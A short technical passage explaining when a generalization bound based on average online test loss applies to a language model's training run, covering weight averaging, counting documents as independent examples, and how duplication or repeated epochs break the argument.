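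The guarantee covers the average test loss over the run, not that of the final weights. If the loss is convex, averaging the weights gives a model whose test loss is no higher than that average. Otherwise, we can apply the inequality to only the last part of the run. In a run on 10 million documents, the last 1% gives a margin of about 0.005. If the loss is still falling quickly, as at the end of a learning-rate decay, the average over this last part is higher than the final model's test loss, and a separate test set gives a better estimate.

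The examples must also be new and independent. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so for a language model N has to count documents instead of tokens. The argument fails if documents are duplicated or training continues into a second epoch, because the weights may already have learned from the example used to test them. If the mix of data changes during training, the guarantee applies to the mix in use at each step.
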